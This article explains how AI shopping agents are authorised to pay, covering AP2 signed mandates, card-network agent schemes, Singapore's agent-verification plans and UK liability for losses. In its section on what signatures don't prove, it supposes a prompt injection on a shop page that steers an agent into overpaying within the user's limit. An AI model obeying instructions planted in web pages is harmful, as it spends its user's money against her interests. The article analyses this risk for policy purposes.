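Companies that supply personal agents are often outside finance. In *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), the FCA and the British regulators for competition, data protection and communications set out how existing law applies to these agents. The four regulators then wrote to ministers on 16 November. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open".

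### How a signed mandate works

Engineers have meanwhile been working on the narrower problem of how an agent can prove that its user authorised a purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, version 0.2 followed in April 2026, when Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for signing in without passwords.

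The protocol turns a mandate into a digital document that the user signs. The user's device calculates the signature from the document and a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has since changed the document. If someone altered a £450 limit to £4,500, the check would fail.

AP2's documentation describes two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the payment network, the merchant's payment processor and the firm that holds the user's payment details. Each type can be open or closed. An open mandate contains the user's conditions before anyone has chosen a product, and a closed one authorises a particular purchase. Some descriptions still use the names from AP2's first version, which were "intent", "cart"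 and "payment" mandates.

A user who is present can approve the final basket. Open mandates are for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. In both cases AP2 only records the approval, and the money moves through an existing system. According to Eco, a payments company, that system could be a card network, a bank transfer or a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar.

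### Buying a washing machine

Suppose the nurse's washing machine breaks during a week of night shifts. She asks a shopping agent to buy a new one that holds at least 8 kg, arrives by Saturday and costs no more than £450. The agent finds a suitable machine for £429.

| Step | What happens | What someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The nurse sets conditions | She signs an open Checkout Mandate for the size and delivery date, and an open Payment Mandate for up to £450 on her debit card | She can check that both match her request |
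| 2. The agent chooses | It finds the £429 machine, and the retailer confirms the model, price and a Friday delivery | The agent compares the offer with her conditions |
| 3. The agent commits to the purchase | It presents a closed Checkout Mandate for that exact order | The retailer checks the signatures, the order and her conditions |
| 4. The agent authorises payment | It presents a closed Payment Mandate for £429, which refers to the same order | Her card wallet, the network and the processor check the signatures, card, amount and limit |
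| 5. The money moves | Her bank approves or declines the card payment | The bank makes its usual checks, and can also use any mandate evidence that the network passes on |

Separating the two mandates protects her privacy. The retailer doesn't need her card details to check the order, and the payment firms don't need to know why she wants an 8 kg drum. The separation may also hide her £450 budget from a retailer that would otherwise raise its price to match.

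The signed documents link the customer's conditions to the order and the payment. They are better evidence than a login record because they show what she authorised as well as which credentials someone used. How much they help depends on the dispute.

| What went wrong | What the mandates can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer charges £479 | The agent authorised £429, and her limit was £450 | Very little |
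| A thief uses her unlocked phone to sign | Her key signed the mandates | Whether she was holding the phone |
| The machine never arrives | What the retailer agreed to supply | Whether it delivered |
| The agent buys an overpriced machine | The price was within her limit | Why the agent chose it |

Other protocols could cover some of these gaps. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026), a draft technical standard, proposes linking AP2's mandates to separate records of delivery, settlement and disputes. AP2 would then supply only the evidence of authorisation.

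### What a valid signature doesn't prove

The last case in the table is the hardest. Suppose the agent pays £449 for a machine that another shop sells for £320, so the nurse spends £129 more than she needed to. Every check still passes, because the signatures are valid, the drum holds 8 kg, delivery is on Friday and the price is below £450.

The agent may have searched badly, its supplier may earn a commission from the more expensive shop, or the shop's page may have contained a prompt injection that steered the agent away from competitors. The mandates would look the same in all three cases, so an investigator would need a record of the pages the agent read and the offers it compared. The agent's supplier probably holds that record, and the bank and the nurse may have no right to see it.

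AP2's designers say that signed proof of the user's intent directly addresses the risk of agent error. It does so for errors that break one of her conditions, such as an order for a £4,290 machine, but not for a poor choice that meets them all. The £450 limit still caps what she can lose on this purchase, much as payment limits reduce a bank's losses when its agent follows an attacker's instructions.

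A mandate can also be wrong from the start. If the nurse asked for a machine "big enough for five people" and the agent translated this as 6 kg, she might sign without noticing at the end of a night shift. Her signature would prove that she approved the mandate, even though it didn't reflect what she wanted. She could reduce both risks by naming three models and two shops, but she would have to do most of the shopping herself to choose them.

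Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, explains why the difficulty grows with longer chains. An agent may rely on a model from one company, data from another and a wallet from a third, and may hand part of its task to another agent. He therefore argues that someone has to establish whether every economically important step stayed within the mandate, as well as whether a person or account had authority. For the washing machine, those steps would include the search as well as the payment.

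### The card networks' schemes

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, helps merchants recognise agents. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature before treating the agent as a customer instead of blocking it as a bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, focuses instead on the payment credential. It registers agents and gives them tokens that replace the customer's card number and work only within the permissions the customer has granted.

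In the example, Visa's scheme would help the retailer identify the agent, Mastercard's would restrict how the agent could use the nurse's card, and AP2 would preserve her conditions. These functions could complement one another, but Mills warns that the emerging standards for identifying agents don't work together, which could leave customers with different rules on liability and cancellation on each platform. If the nurse stopped trusting her agent, she might have to withdraw its authority in several places. Small firms would also have to pay to support several schemes.

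### Singapore's "know your agent" protocol

MAS plans a common protocol that would give banks more information about customers' agents. Its name echoes "know your customer", the checks that banks make before opening an account. Goh reports that it would cover an agent's identity, whom it represents, its authority and mandate, and its origins and reliability. The bank could then decide what to let the agent do and give it a dedicated secure channel, so customers wouldn't need to share their passwords.

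A bank might let a well-tested agent pay regular bills but give an unfamiliar one read-only access. Chia said that agents with more discretion and impact need stronger assurance and controls. Han makes a similar argument about autonomy and evidence.

Reliability will be the hardest item to supply. A bank can verify an identity or a signature when a request arrives, but somebody would have to test an agent's reliability and retest it after each update. Goh doesn't specify who would do the testing.

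The protocol belongs to a new phase of SAFR. Separately, MAS and the Future of Finance Institute will set up a sandbox that combines agents with programmable digital money. One use is corporate treasury management, in which an agent would monitor a company's cash and upcoming bills. It would then move money using tokenised deposits, which are ordinary bank deposits held as tokens on a digital ledger. The company would set the mandate, and the bank would set the controls and decide which instructions to accept.

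In the other use, customers' agents would pay with tokenised deposits or stablecoins after a bank or payment firm had verified their identity and authority. Digital money can settle quickly, so the recipient of a mistaken transfer could spend it before the customer notices. The sandbox will therefore need to test refunds and corrections as well as successful payments.

### Who should bear the losses

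The Mills Review notes the Law Commission's view that AI systems have no legal personality in English law, so nobody can sue an agent over a loss. The customer, the bank, the merchant or the agent's supplier has to bear it.

Singapore's cyber and digital agencies advised on 6 November that users remain responsible for how they use personal agents and may be liable for what the agents do, depending on the circumstances and the law (EconoTimes, *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act*, 2026). This gives people a reason to set careful limits. But the nurse has no practical way to test whether a shopping agent resists manipulation, so making her pay for every mistake would do little to improve agents.

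Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must generally refund a payment promptly if the customer didn't authorise it. A record that somebody used the customer's card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment. If the agent had paid £600 despite the nurse's £450 limit, the signed mandate would be strong evidence that she hadn't authorised that amount. If she had handed over her password, the bank could argue that she had failed to keep it safe.

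The £449 purchase is different because she authorised payments up to £450. A right to refunds for unauthorised payments probably wouldn't help her, even if a hidden instruction had misled the agent. The FCA and the Treasury are considering whether payment rules need to change for agents, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. Mills wants the FCA to set expectations for allocating responsibility clearly, but he doesn't propose a formula for dividing losses.

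A sensible rule would put each loss on the party best placed to prevent it. If a payment broke a limit that the bank could have checked, the bank should pay. A retailer that charged more than the agreed price should return the difference. If the agent chose badly within its mandate because of a fault or a manipulated web page, its supplier should usually pay, since only the supplier can improve the agent. Customers would still bear the cost of instructions they came to regret. The supplier would have to keep records of the agent's search and disclose them in a dispute, because otherwise nobody could tell a fault from a disappointing purchase.

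Such a rule would be hard to enforce against a supplier outside the FCA's reach. Albu reports the regulator's warning that a company can't avoid authorisation just by calling itself a technology provider, and that giving financial advice or providing payment services may require it. A shopping agent that only chooses a washing machine might not need authorisation. The nurse might then have to rely on general consumer law or the supplier's terms of service to recover her £129.
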